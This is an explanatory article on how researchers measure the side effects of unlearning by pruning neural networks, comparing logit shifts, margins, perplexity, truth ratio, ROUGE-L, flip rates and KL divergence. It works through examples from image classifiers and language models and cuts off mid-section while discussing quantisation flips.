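# Measuring the side effects of unlearning by pruning: logit shifts, retention scores and ROUGE-L

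## What is pruned, and what counts as damage?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. A person may invoke a legal right to erasure, or a developer may decide that a model has learned a skill too dangerous to release. Pruning, the permanent removal of weights, neurons, attention heads or layers, is one way to do it. Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller and cheaper to run, so they look for parts that contribute little to its performance. In unlearning, they look for parts that matter only for what the model is meant to lose. Such parts are hard to find, and most cuts also have side effects, which are changes in what the model does elsewhere.

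### From logits to generated text

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting values are called activations, and the unit that produces each one is a neuron. The final layer gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit. An image classifier has one logit per class, and a language model has one per token (a word or piece of a word) in its fixed vocabulary.

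The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit z and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "bird". The probabilities are then 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits, as Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* notes.

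A language model repeats this calculation for every token it generates. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is likely to have a high probability as the next token. Once it is added to the text, the model calculates new probabilities, and "Darwin" may then be the most probable token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next calculation. A small shift in the logits early in an answer can therefore change the rest of the sentence, or make no difference if the same token remains the most probable.

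Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave it in view of the tokens before it, averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and exponentiates the result:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, and when it doubles, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has halved.

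### Unlearning and its reference model

The formal account of unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, which is everything else. The retrained reference is a model trained from the start on the retain set alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) defines unlearning as exact if, over the randomness of training, the unlearned model's parameters have the same distribution as the reference's. Matching the reference's outputs on a finite list of prompts does not meet that definition.

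Researchers can train the reference model for a small image classifier. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that this is generally not possible for a large language model, because the training data are too vast and outside auditors often have no access to them. Researchers instead compare the model before and after the intervention, which does not show how it differs from the reference. For example, if a classifier is meant to forget wolves, a model retrained without them would no longer mistake huskies for wolves, so its accuracy on huskies might well rise. A before-and-after comparison would count that rise as a side effect, even though the ideal model would show it too.

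Pruning complicates the choice of reference further, since removing part of a network changes its outputs even when no unlearning is intended. In *PruneForget*, Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026) account for this in image classifiers by using a reference model that is retrained without the forget set and then pruned. In one control, the forget set was a random 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model that was pruned with no unlearning differed from the reference by only 0.43 percentage points, averaged over forget, retain and test accuracy. With a forget set of this sort, a good average is therefore weak evidence that anything was forgotten.

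For language models, the TOFU benchmark works around the missing reference by using invented facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They then finetuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, which means they continued training the finished models on this new data. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the facts are invented, they should not appear in the models' earlier training data, and a model finetuned only on the remaining authors can serve as the reference. This reference starts from the same pretrained base, so it is not strictly a retrained model, but it needs only one short finetuning run, whereas full retraining would be infeasible. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

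TOFU also tests for side effects on the other invented authors, real authors and world facts, which are progressively further from the target. Maini and colleagues tried a gradient-based unlearning method on Llama-2-7B with ten authors as the forget set. Scores dropped sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. If they had tested only world facts, the method would have looked almost harmless. The benchmark's scores use answer probabilities and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and are averaged into one utility score.

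### Selective pruning, step by step

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, use "unlearning" more broadly, to mean removing an ability. Their forget set is a collection of examples of that ability, and they don't claim it contains every training record behind it. Their main target was programming, so the forget set held source code from GitHub. The retain set came from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, with most of the code filtered out. They had no retrained model as a reference in these experiments, so all their comparisons are between the model before and after pruning.

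Their method removes single neurons, mostly from the feed-forward layers. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, alternates these with attention layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. A feed-forward layer with input z calculates

f(z) = W_out · σ(W_in · z + b_in) + b_out

where W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are constants added on, and σ is the non-linear function. The neurons in question are the entries of the middle vector, before multiplication by W_out. Most of them stay close to zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots reason that a neuron which departs from zero on code, and hardly ever on other text, is probably there for code. The procedure follows from that:

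1. Run the model on samples of both sets, with 100,000 next-token predictions as the sample size, and record the activations of every neuron.
2. For each neuron, calculate its importance on each set. The default is the mean absolute activation; the alternatives are the root mean square, the standard deviation, and the share of inputs on which the activation is above zero.
3. Divide the importance on the forget set by the importance on the retain set, with a small constant ε in the denominator to avoid division by zero.
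4. Take the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest ratios and set their incoming and outgoing weights and biases to zero.
5. Measure all importances again on the pruned model, and repeat.

After 50 rounds, no feed-forward neurons remain. In practice you would stop much earlier, for instance when accuracy on the retain set has dropped by an agreed amount.

Because the score is a ratio, a neuron that is very active on the target can still score low and be kept. A neuron with a mean absolute activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6, so it is pruned before one with 4.0 on code and 2.0 on general text, which scores about 2. Activation is also only a proxy for influence, since a neuron's effect on the model's output depends on its outgoing weights and on how later layers process the result.

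Step 5 repeats the measurement because of self-repair, in which other parts of the network can partly take over the work of a disabled component. The benefit was modest. On OPT-1.3B, pruning everything based on a single measurement did slightly better in the early rounds, by a margin close to statistical error. It went wrong only in the late rounds, when code performance improved again over several consecutive cuts.

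### What selective pruning cost

The main results are for OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Pochinkov and Schoots measured accuracy as the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was right. In OPT-6.7B, the largest version they pruned, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 5% when code accuracy had fallen by roughly 35%, and by about 20% when code accuracy had fallen by about 80%. The later cuts were therefore less selective than the first ones. Some of the loss on general text may have been intended, because the filter had not removed all the code from the Pile.

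Perplexity rose 64-fold on code but only twofold on general text, though a doubling is still a large side effect. The same researchers also pruned Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic output, removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in the first round. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.90 to 7.94, and accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round of the same size, MMLU accuracy fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. The researchers suspect that the second round removed a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations. Damage can therefore increase abruptly, so a mild result after one round is weak evidence about the next.

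The choice of component also mattered in OPT-1.3B, where the largest gap between the fall on code and the fall on general text was 59.6 points with feed-forward pruning and 28.4 with attention pruning. In Pythia-1.4B the two gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots attribute this difference between the models to dropout, a technique that switches off activations at random during training, which was used for OPT but not for Pythia. That is plausible, but the model families differ in other ways too, and they did not train the same model with and without dropout. Each figure is also the largest gap in a run of 50 rounds, so someone who stops at a different round will get a less selective result.

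A single image class is easier to remove. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, selective pruning reduced accuracy on the "rocket" class from 93.9% to zero and accuracy on the remaining classes from 89.8% to 89.4%. A retrained reference model, whose results were quoted from earlier work, scored 90.1% on the remaining classes and also zero on "rocket".

Later methods kept the ratio. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies it to models that handle both images and text, and finetunes them after pruning. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar method, MANU, which combines four importance functions into one score. It is less clear whether networks contain enough separable parts for such methods. In one configuration of OLMo-1B, a small language model, *SIMU* (2025) labelled 1,768 neurons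 as critical to the forget set alone and 14,968 as "dual", meaning they also mattered to the retain set.

Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, similarly sorted the weights of small networks and found that only 0.06% served the forget set exclusively. The exact percentage is not very reliable, because it depends on quantile cutoffs they chose themselves. When they tried to delete a subclass, which shares most of its weights with its parent class, a ResNet-18 classifier kept 74.3% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 24.0% for the retrained reference. When weights are shared this widely, pruning has to either leave part of the target in place or damage whatever else uses those weights.

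### Three kinds of damage

"Damage" can mean three things here. The model's outputs can change, so that the logits, probabilities or generated words for a retained input differ from those before pruning. The model can lose a capability, which means it gets worse at a task it should still be able to do. Its internal computation can also change, whether or not its outputs do.

A lower score on a fixed test means that the network's outputs have changed, and therefore its computation has too, at least when decoding is deterministic. But the computation can also change without lowering the score. In the cat photograph above, pruning might lower the logit for "cat" from 5 to 4, which changes the probability but not the answer. A pruned network may also give its old outputs on every test image because a backup component has taken over the removed component's function, and the next cut could then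 do more harm than the test results suggest. Xu and colleagues include part of this distinction in their criteria for successful removal, which require performance on retained tasks to stay above one threshold and deviation on inputs outside the target to stay below another.

The measures in use differ in which kind of damage they observe directly:

| Measure | What goes into it | What it observes directly |
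|---|---|---|
| Logit shift | The correct answer's logit before and after | Changed outputs |
| Margin | The correct answer's logit minus the highest rival logit | Changed outputs, if compared before and after |
| KL divergence | Two whole probability distributions | Changed outputs |
| Flips | The chosen answers before and after | Changed outputs, where they alter the answer |
| Perplexity | The probabilities of the correct tokens in a text | Capability, for next-token prediction only |
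| Retention score | Performance outside the forget set | Lost capability, on the tasks in the test |
| ROUGE-L | Generated text and a reference text | Word overlap; changed outputs if the reference is the model's old text |
| Comparison of activations, linear probe | Values inside the network | Internal computation, or what a simple classifier can read from it |

The last column does not include removal of knowledge, which is a claim about the forget set. A model can score low on that set and still hold knowledge it no longer expresses. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression, where the output is blocked but the influence of the data may be recoverable. The coding experiments do not settle whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test how quickly the pruned models could relearn to code, because retraining was too expensive. They also could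 not say whether pruning had removed knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle prompts in the format of code.

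## What does a change in the correct answer's logit show?

The logit shift is the correct answer's logit after pruning minus its logit before pruning, measured on the same input. It takes less calculation than any other measure in the table above. A model's choice depends on how the correct answer's logit compares with the others, so the shift alone can suggest damage where there is none or miss real damage. This limits the natural reading of a fall as weaker evidence for the correct answer, which *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies to an image classifier.

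### Four ways to measure one change

Let z stand for a logit, p for a probability, ln for the natural logarithm and c for the correct answer. One pair of outputs, before and after, gives four measures:

- the logit shift, which is the change in z_c
- the change in probability, p_c
- the change in log-probability, ln p_c
- the change in margin, where the margin is m = z_c − max z_j, taken over all answers j other than c

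The margin is positive when the model's top answer is correct and negative when it is wrong. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) defines the margin the same way for classifiers that unlearn a class.

The cat photograph earlier had the same probabilities with logits of 15, 13 and 11 as with 5, 3 and 1. The same holds whenever pruning adds a constant k to every logit:

exp(z_c + k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + k) = eᵏ exp(z_c) / (eᵏ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = p_c

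The factor eᵏ cancels, so the other three measures are zero, while the logit shift equals k, which can be any number. A raw shift therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the other logits changed. Training does not fix the logits' common level either, because the usual loss, −ln p_c, depends only on probabilities, so two models with identical output probabilities can have logits at different levels.

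Here is an example with four possible answers, of which the first is correct:

| Logits | Logit shift | Probability | Change in log-probability | Margin | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: (4, 2, 1, 0) | – | 0.83 | – | 2 | correct |
| After: (2, 0, −1, −2) | −2 | 0.83 | 0 | 2 | correct |
| After: (4, 4.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.37 | −0.81 | −0.5 | wrong |
| After: (6, 3, 1.5, 0) | +2 | 0.94 | +0.12 | 3 | correct |

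In the example with a shift of −2, the model behaves exactly as before. In the one with a shift of 0, the model gets the question wrong because a wrong answer's logit rose by 2.5. In the one with a shift of +2, all the logits are 1.5 times what they were, so the model is more confident but ranks the answers as before.

The log-probability is related to the logit by

Δ ln p_c = Δz_c − Δ ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

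The last term grows whenever any answer's logit rises, and it accounts for the whole loss of 0.81 in the case where the correct answer's logit did not change.

Some researchers use raw logits anyway. *RI-Prune* (2026) studies models that take several images as input, and it prunes pieces of the visual input rather than weights. It records the logit of the correct option's token in a multiple-choice question, both with the full visual input and with all of it masked, and compares each pruning method with a random selection of the same size. These reference points make the logits somewhat easier to interpret. But masking part of an image could shift the logits of all the options together, and using the correct option's margin over the others would remove that shared shift.

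### What can move a single logit

In a standard classifier, the final layer calculates the logit of class k as

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where h is the vector of activations that reaches the layer, w_k is a vector of weights for the class, and b_k is a constant, the bias. If pruning earlier in the network changes h by some vector d, the logit of class k moves by w_k · d. When this product is the same for every class, the outputs stay as they were. In practice you would expect a mixture of a shared movement and differences between classes, and only the differences affect the probabilities. The same linear form lets researchers split a logit into contributions from different components, as *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) does for GPT-2.

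A logit can also move while h stays the same. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a shortcut that lowers the biases of the classes to be forgotten. If the biases are low enough, accuracy on those classes falls to zero, although the features the network extracts from the images are unchanged. This is a form of the behavioural suppression described earlier, and it can produce a very large negative logit shift on the forget set.

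This shortcut also affects retained classes. Suppose the earlier classifier, which has to forget wolves, gives a photograph of a husky logits of 3 for "husky", 2.5 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat". Lowering the "wolf" bias by 10 produces a logit shift of 0 for "husky", but raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.95 and its margin from 0.5 to 3. As before, these increases do not indicate damage.

Ha and colleagues deal with this by adjusting the baseline. They take the original model's probabilities, set those of the forgotten classes to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. In the husky example the adjusted baseline is also 0.95, so there is no side effect to report. They then measure how far the unlearned model's whole distribution is from this baseline, for example with KL divergence. They test on slightly altered forget-set images close to the boundary with other classes, where margins are small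 and they expect most of the side effects.

### Why probabilities near 0 and 1 hide changes

When there are only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one depends on the margin alone:

p_c = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Halving the margin from 10 to 5 lowers the probability by less than 0.7 percentage points, from 0.99995 to 0.993. A fall in the margin from −5 to −10 also lowers it by less than 0.7 points, from 0.0067 to 0.000045.

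Log-probabilities solve the problem when the correct answer's probability is near 0, where ln p_c falls from about −5 to about −10. When the probability is near 1, ln p_c is almost as flat as the probability, moving from −0.00005 to −0.0067. The loss is then visible in the wrong answer's log-probability, which rises from −10 to −5, or in the margin. Such hidden losses matter in pruning because the next round of cuts starts from the reduced margin.

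Sharma, for example, studied a ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations. This second network re-expresses them as a large set of features, most of which are inactive on any given input. Sharma then either blurred the image patches where a chosen feature was most active or set the feature to zero. Unlike pruning, these ablations are temporary, but a pruning study would use the same output measures.

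One feature responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737. Sharma blurred one patch at a time, for 50 patches. On average, the correct class's logit fell by 0.784 and its margin over the highest rival logit fell by 1.395, so the highest rival logit must have risen by about 0.61. Yet the probability fell by only 0.002 on average, and no prediction changed. Someone looking only at the probability would have concluded that the patch hardly mattered.

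Blurring a larger region of three by three patches had stronger effects, and it is instructive to compare the 737 feature with another that responded to the Boeing 747:

| Average effect of blurring the larger region | Boeing 737 feature | Boeing 747 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the correct class's logit | 4.303 | 4.629 |
| Fall in the margin | 5.693 | 4.622 |
| Fall in the probability | 0.139 | 0.300 |
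| Share of predictions that changed | 4% | 22% |

The logits fell by similar amounts, but predictions changed more than five times as often in the 747 examples. Even the change in margin is misleading here, since the 737 examples lost more margin but their predictions changed less often, probably because their margins were larger to begin with. A fall of 5 reverses the answer if the margin started at 3 but not if it started at 12, so a change in margin is best reported with the starting value.

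The logit is useful for testing whether a component has any effect at all, because it can show changes too small to notice in the probability. When Sharma set single features to zero across the whole image, the correct class's logit fell by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.000 for randomly chosen features. The average probability fell by less than 0.001, and none of the predictions changed.

### Logit scales differ between models

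In real networks, larger weights in the final layer spread the logits further apart without changing their order, as in the last row of the four-answer example, where all logits grew by half. How large the weights become depends on training length, penalties for large weights and other settings. A shift of −2 is therefore serious in a model whose typical margin is 3 but minor in one whose typical margin is 30. Dividing each shift by the model's typical margin makes the comparison fairer, but recalculating that margin after pruning also removes any real change in confidence.

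Finetuning can change the scale even without pruning. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) finetuned an unpruned image classifier with the recipe normally used to repair pruned ones. Its mean confidence (the probability of its top answer) rose from 0.78 to 0.89, while its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. If a pruning study includes such a repair step, a rise in the correct answer's probability may come from the finetuning and doesn't necessarily mean that the model got better.

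### A pruned image classifier

Zhang's main experiments measure how pruning itself changes the correct class's log-probability. The model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Zhang removed 70% of its weights in one step, without finetuning afterwards, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. One version used magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and the other used Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. For each of 100 hand-picked classes, Zhang defined damage as the drop in the mean log-probability of the correct class. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change this measure.

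Zhang then tried to undo the damage one class at a time. Before pruning, an optimisation procedure had found a "circuit" for each class, a small set of activations that roughly reproduces the model's decisions about that class when all other activations are held at their averages. Zhang put back the pruned weights in that class's circuit, which were a few percent of the weights in the transformer's blocks. This undid 93% of the total drop in log-probability after Wanda pruning and 81% after magnitude pruning. Putting back the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or from random parts of the network, undid at most 42%.

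The American alligator class had the largest drop. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 48% with pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored its circuit, but the log-probability recovered only 79% of its loss. The model must still have given the correct label a lower probability on some alligator images than it did before pruning, even though it labelled the same share of them correctly. The percentage doesn't show the absolute size of the loss, so the remaining 21% could be trivial or substantial.

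This measure can also improve when the class has not been repaired. In the same experiments, Zhang also chose weights to restore by calculating which ones would most affect the class's score in the pruned model. With some of these choices, the rate at which the model predicted the class for pictures of other things rose by 60 to 88 percentage points. Zhang rightly did not count this as a repair. It resembles the bias shortcut in reverse, since a network that favours "alligator" for every image will also give real alligators a high log-probability. Ruling this out requires measuring the same class on images where it is the wrong answer.

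### Answers of several tokens

When a language model's answer has several tokens, the probability of the complete answer a to a question q is the product of the token probabilities:

P(a|q) = p(a₁|q) · p(a₂|q, a₁) · p(a₃|q, a₁, a₂) · …

This product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens scores 0.59 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.12, although the model is equally sure of each word. Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, therefore follow the TOFU benchmark and use the length-normalised probability

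P(a|q)^(1/|a|)

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or 1 divided by the perplexity of the answer. Both answers in the example now score 0.9.

The drawback is that the tokens of an answer are not equally important. In "The author was born in the city of Lisbon", nearly all the words could be the same whatever the city was. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens at 0.9 each, and pruning reduces the one token that carries the fact to 0.001:

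| Answer of 20 tokens | Product of the probabilities | Length-normalised probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| One token at 0.001, the rest at 0.9 | 0.00014 | 0.64 |
| Every token at 0.64 | 0.00013 | 0.64 |

The fact has become 900 times less likely, but the normalised score has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.64. A model in which every token fell to 0.64 would get the same score, yet with greedy decoding it would still write the full answer correctly, because each correct token is more probable than all the alternatives together. The model with one token at 0.001 would almost certainly name another city. The drop in the score also depends on the answer's length. In an answer of only 5 tokens, the same loss of one fact would bring the score down to 0.23.

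It would help to score only the tokens that carry the fact. To find them, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, run the model twice, once with the original question and once with all its nouns masked. For each token of the correct answer, they take the absolute difference between its log-probabilities in the two runs. A large difference suggests that the token depends on what the question is about. They combine this difference with the model's uncertainty at that position, since masking can miss facts that the model has learned only weakly. They select tokens to target the unlearning, but an evaluator could use the same selection to report the change in log-probability on those tokens alone.

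Probabilities also vary enormously from token to token, and Qiu and colleagues note that this makes metrics based on them unstable. They describe an alternative, which is the rank of the correct token when all tokens are sorted by probability. Adding a constant to every logit or scaling them all up does not change the ranks, so in the four-answer example the rank would change only in the case with the wrong answer. But the rank also stays the same when the correct token's margin shrinks without changing the order.

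### The truth ratio

The probability of a reference answer depends partly on its wording. Finetuning on a set of questions and answers can raise the probability of the exact sentences in that set, whatever it does for the facts. Maini and colleagues introduced the truth ratio in TOFU to reduce this problem. It uses a paraphrase of the correct answer and several wrong answers in a similar format:

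truth ratio = mean of P(wrong answer|q)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased correct answer|q)^(1/length)

A ratio near 0 means that the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, and a ratio of 1 means that it gives them the same probability. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o write five wrong answers for each question. For retained knowledge, they report 1 minus the ratio, or zero if the ratio is above 1, so that higher scores are better.

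The truth ratio works somewhat like a margin for whole answers, because it compares the correct answer with specific wrong answers. If pruning makes a model less fluent and halves the normalised probability of every candidate, the ratio stays the same. Unlike the margin, which uses only the strongest alternative, the ratio uses the average of the wrong answers. If the paraphrased correct answer scores 0.6, one wrong answer scores 0.9 and the other four score 0.05 each, the mean of the wrong answers is 0.22 and the truth ratio is 0.37. That looks like a clear preference for the truth, although the model gives one wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

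Length normalisation also affects this score. In the 20-token example, the wrong answers might differ from the right one only in the token for the city. If the model gives the right city a probability of 0.9 and each wrong city 0.001, the normalised scores are 0.90 and 0.64. The truth ratio is then 0.71, so the model scores only 0.29 out of 1, even though it gives the right city 900 times the probability of each wrong one.

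Scores of this kind should therefore be reported alongside the unpruned model's score. Choi and colleagues combined probability, truth ratio and ROUGE-L into a "retain quality" out of 100, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 51.2 before any unlearning. A smaller model, Phi-3.5-Mini, rose from 34.9 to 47.3 after one unlearning method that also trains on retained questions, but its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 56.9% on the ARC-Challenge science questions and from 75.3% to 69.4% on CommonsenseQA. Its retain quality probably rose because the training made answers in the style of the retained data more likely.

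### Scoring with the reference answer supplied

Another limitation of all these scores for longer answers is that they do not test what the model would write by itself. To calculate the probability of the tenth token, for example, the evaluator gives the model the first nine tokens of the reference answer, whether or not the model would have written them. This procedure, called teacher forcing, is quick and gives the same result every time.

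The supplied words can reveal the rest of the answer. In the earlier question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, pruning might reduce the probability of "Charles" to 0.001. Once the evaluator supplies "Charles", the model may still give "Darwin" a probability of 0.99, since that surname often follows it in texts about evolution. If the model had generated the answer itself, it would have started with another name and never reached "Darwin". Under teacher forcing, such an error appears as only one low token probability, no matter how much of the written answer it would have changed.

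The opposite error is possible too, since a model may answer correctly in different words from the reference text, which then has a low probability even though the written answer is fine. Because both errors can occur, evaluators commonly combine answer probability and the truth ratio with scores for generated text, such as ROUGE-L or a rating from another language model, as Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) report in *SEPS*.

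Jeung and colleagues also found that good scores on separate questions may not carry over to longer prompts. They tested one method of unlearning on two of TOFU's invented authors. When they asked each retained question alone, the model's utility, an average that included answer probability and the truth ratio, was 0.72. They then put a retained question and a forget-set question into the same prompt and scored the generated text. The model scored 0.04 on a scale where 1 means that it answered the retained question and withheld the answer to the other.

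## Can answers change while the averages hold steady?

The measures in the previous section describe one example at a time. To judge a whole model, researchers average them over a test set, and the average can stay the same while many of the individual results change. Suppose a test set has four retained photographs, and pruning moves only the correct answer's logit in each. The margin, which is the correct answer's lead over its highest rival, then moves by the same amount:

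| Photograph | Logit shift | Margin before | Margin after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 5 | 7 | correct both times |
| B | −2 | 1 | −1 | correct, then wrong |
| C | +2 | −1 | 1 | wrong, then correct |
| D | −2 | 4 | 2 | correct both times |

The mean logit shift is 0 and accuracy is 75% before and after pruning, yet half the answers changed. The mean absolute shift, which ignores signs, is 2. It shows that the logits moved, but not that the movement changed the answers only for B and C.

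Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. If 990 test images show cats and 10 show lynxes, accuracy on lynxes can fall from 90% to zero while overall accuracy drops by only 0.9 points. If both classes get equal weight, the average drops by 45 points. But in a test with 1,000 classes, losing all accuracy on one class lowers the equally weighted average by at most 0.1 points, so researchers should also list the classes whose accuracy fell most.

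### When an answer flips

A flip is an example whose chosen answer differs before and after the intervention. If m is the original margin and Δm its change, a correct answer becomes wrong when

m + Δm < 0, or equivalently −Δm > m

This is why the answer flipped for photograph B but not for D, although both margins fell by 2. A wrong answer becomes correct when the margin rises by more than its distance below zero. The model can also switch from one wrong answer to another when the second overtakes the first.

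If pruning disturbs all margins by similar amounts, the first examples to flip are those where two answers were almost tied. Targeted pruning may disturb some margins more than others, so an example with a large margin can still flip if it depends heavily on the removed neurons.

Accuracy records only the difference between two kinds of flip:

change in accuracy = share going from wrong to correct − share going from correct to wrong

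The flip rate adds these shares together. Definitions differ on whether to include changes from one wrong answer to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out of its main figures, while *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) counts every change in the most probable token. Including them raises the first paper's figures for the MMLU exam questions by about 43%.

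### Comparing whole distributions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With p for the original model's probabilities and q for the pruned model's,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A simpler alternative is total variation, the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Both are zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Changes on different examples therefore can't cancel out in an average, although many unchanged examples can still dilute a few large changes.

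The following example shows two ways in which pruning might affect a photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Bird | KL | TV | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – | cat |
| After, case 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.15 | dog |
| After, case 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.186 | 0.15 | cat |

The correct answer keeps its probability of 0.40 in both cases, so its change in log-probability is zero. KL divergence and total variation show that the rest of the distribution moved, but not whether the answer changed. KL is more than twice as large in the case where the model still answers "cat", because it depends on ratios of probabilities and the probability of "fox" has fallen to a quarter of its old value. Neither measure shows whether a change was for the worse, since a pruned model that corrected an old mistake would also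 have a positive divergence.

Felicio proves that the top answer can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the two highest original probabilities. The probability the old top answer loses and the probability the new one gains must add up to at least the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. Here the gap is 0.10, so a change requires a total variation of at least 0.05. Case 2's total variation is above 0.05 but its top answer stays the same, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

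### Compression: the images that pruning affects most

Much of the evidence on flips comes from compression, where the goal is a smaller model that behaves like the original. Every flip in compression departs from that goal, whereas unlearning is meant to change answers on the forget set.

An early example is from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 unpruned image classifiers and 30 more at each of several levels of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. For every test image, they found the label that each group predicted most often. If the pruned and unpruned groups disagreed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar. The results for ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet were:

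| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Pruning-identified exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Pruning 70% of the weights lowered accuracy by 1.7 points but changed the most common label for about 6% of the images. Pruning 90% changed it for just over 10%. The losses were also uneven across classes. Among classes whose accuracy changed differently from overall accuracy, those that did worse lost more on average than the others gained.

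The figures for light pruning are less convincing. Hooker and colleagues used a significance threshold of 5%, at which about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would pass by chance alone, so 68 is weak evidence of an effect. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers also produced 2,019 exemplars, more than pruning 30% of the weights did, even though it lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points. Some exemplars may be images on which any two groups of classifiers would disagree. Comparing two unpruned groups would show how many.

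The exemplars were difficult images even before pruning, as expected from the margin argument. Unpruned classifiers labelled 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. The participants judged the official label wrong or impossible to confirm for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of the other images. A fine distinction between similar classes was required for 44% of the exemplars and 9% of the other images. Some flips are therefore harmless. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a classifier that switches from one label to the other has not clearly become worse.

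### Compression: language models with steady accuracy

Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They mostly studied quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and applied six schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Across seven question-answering tasks, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original for most combinations of scheme, task and model, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and wrong. The exception was a careful 8-bit scheme, which flipped between 0.3% and 1.4% of answers on MMLU.

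One result is worth taking apart. A 4-bit version of the smallest Llama 2 model lost 1.5 points of accuracy on MMLU. From the published figures one can work out what happened to all the answers:

| Change after quantisation | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Correct to wrong | 6.1% |
| Wrong to correct | 4.6% |
| One wrong answer to another | 6.0% |

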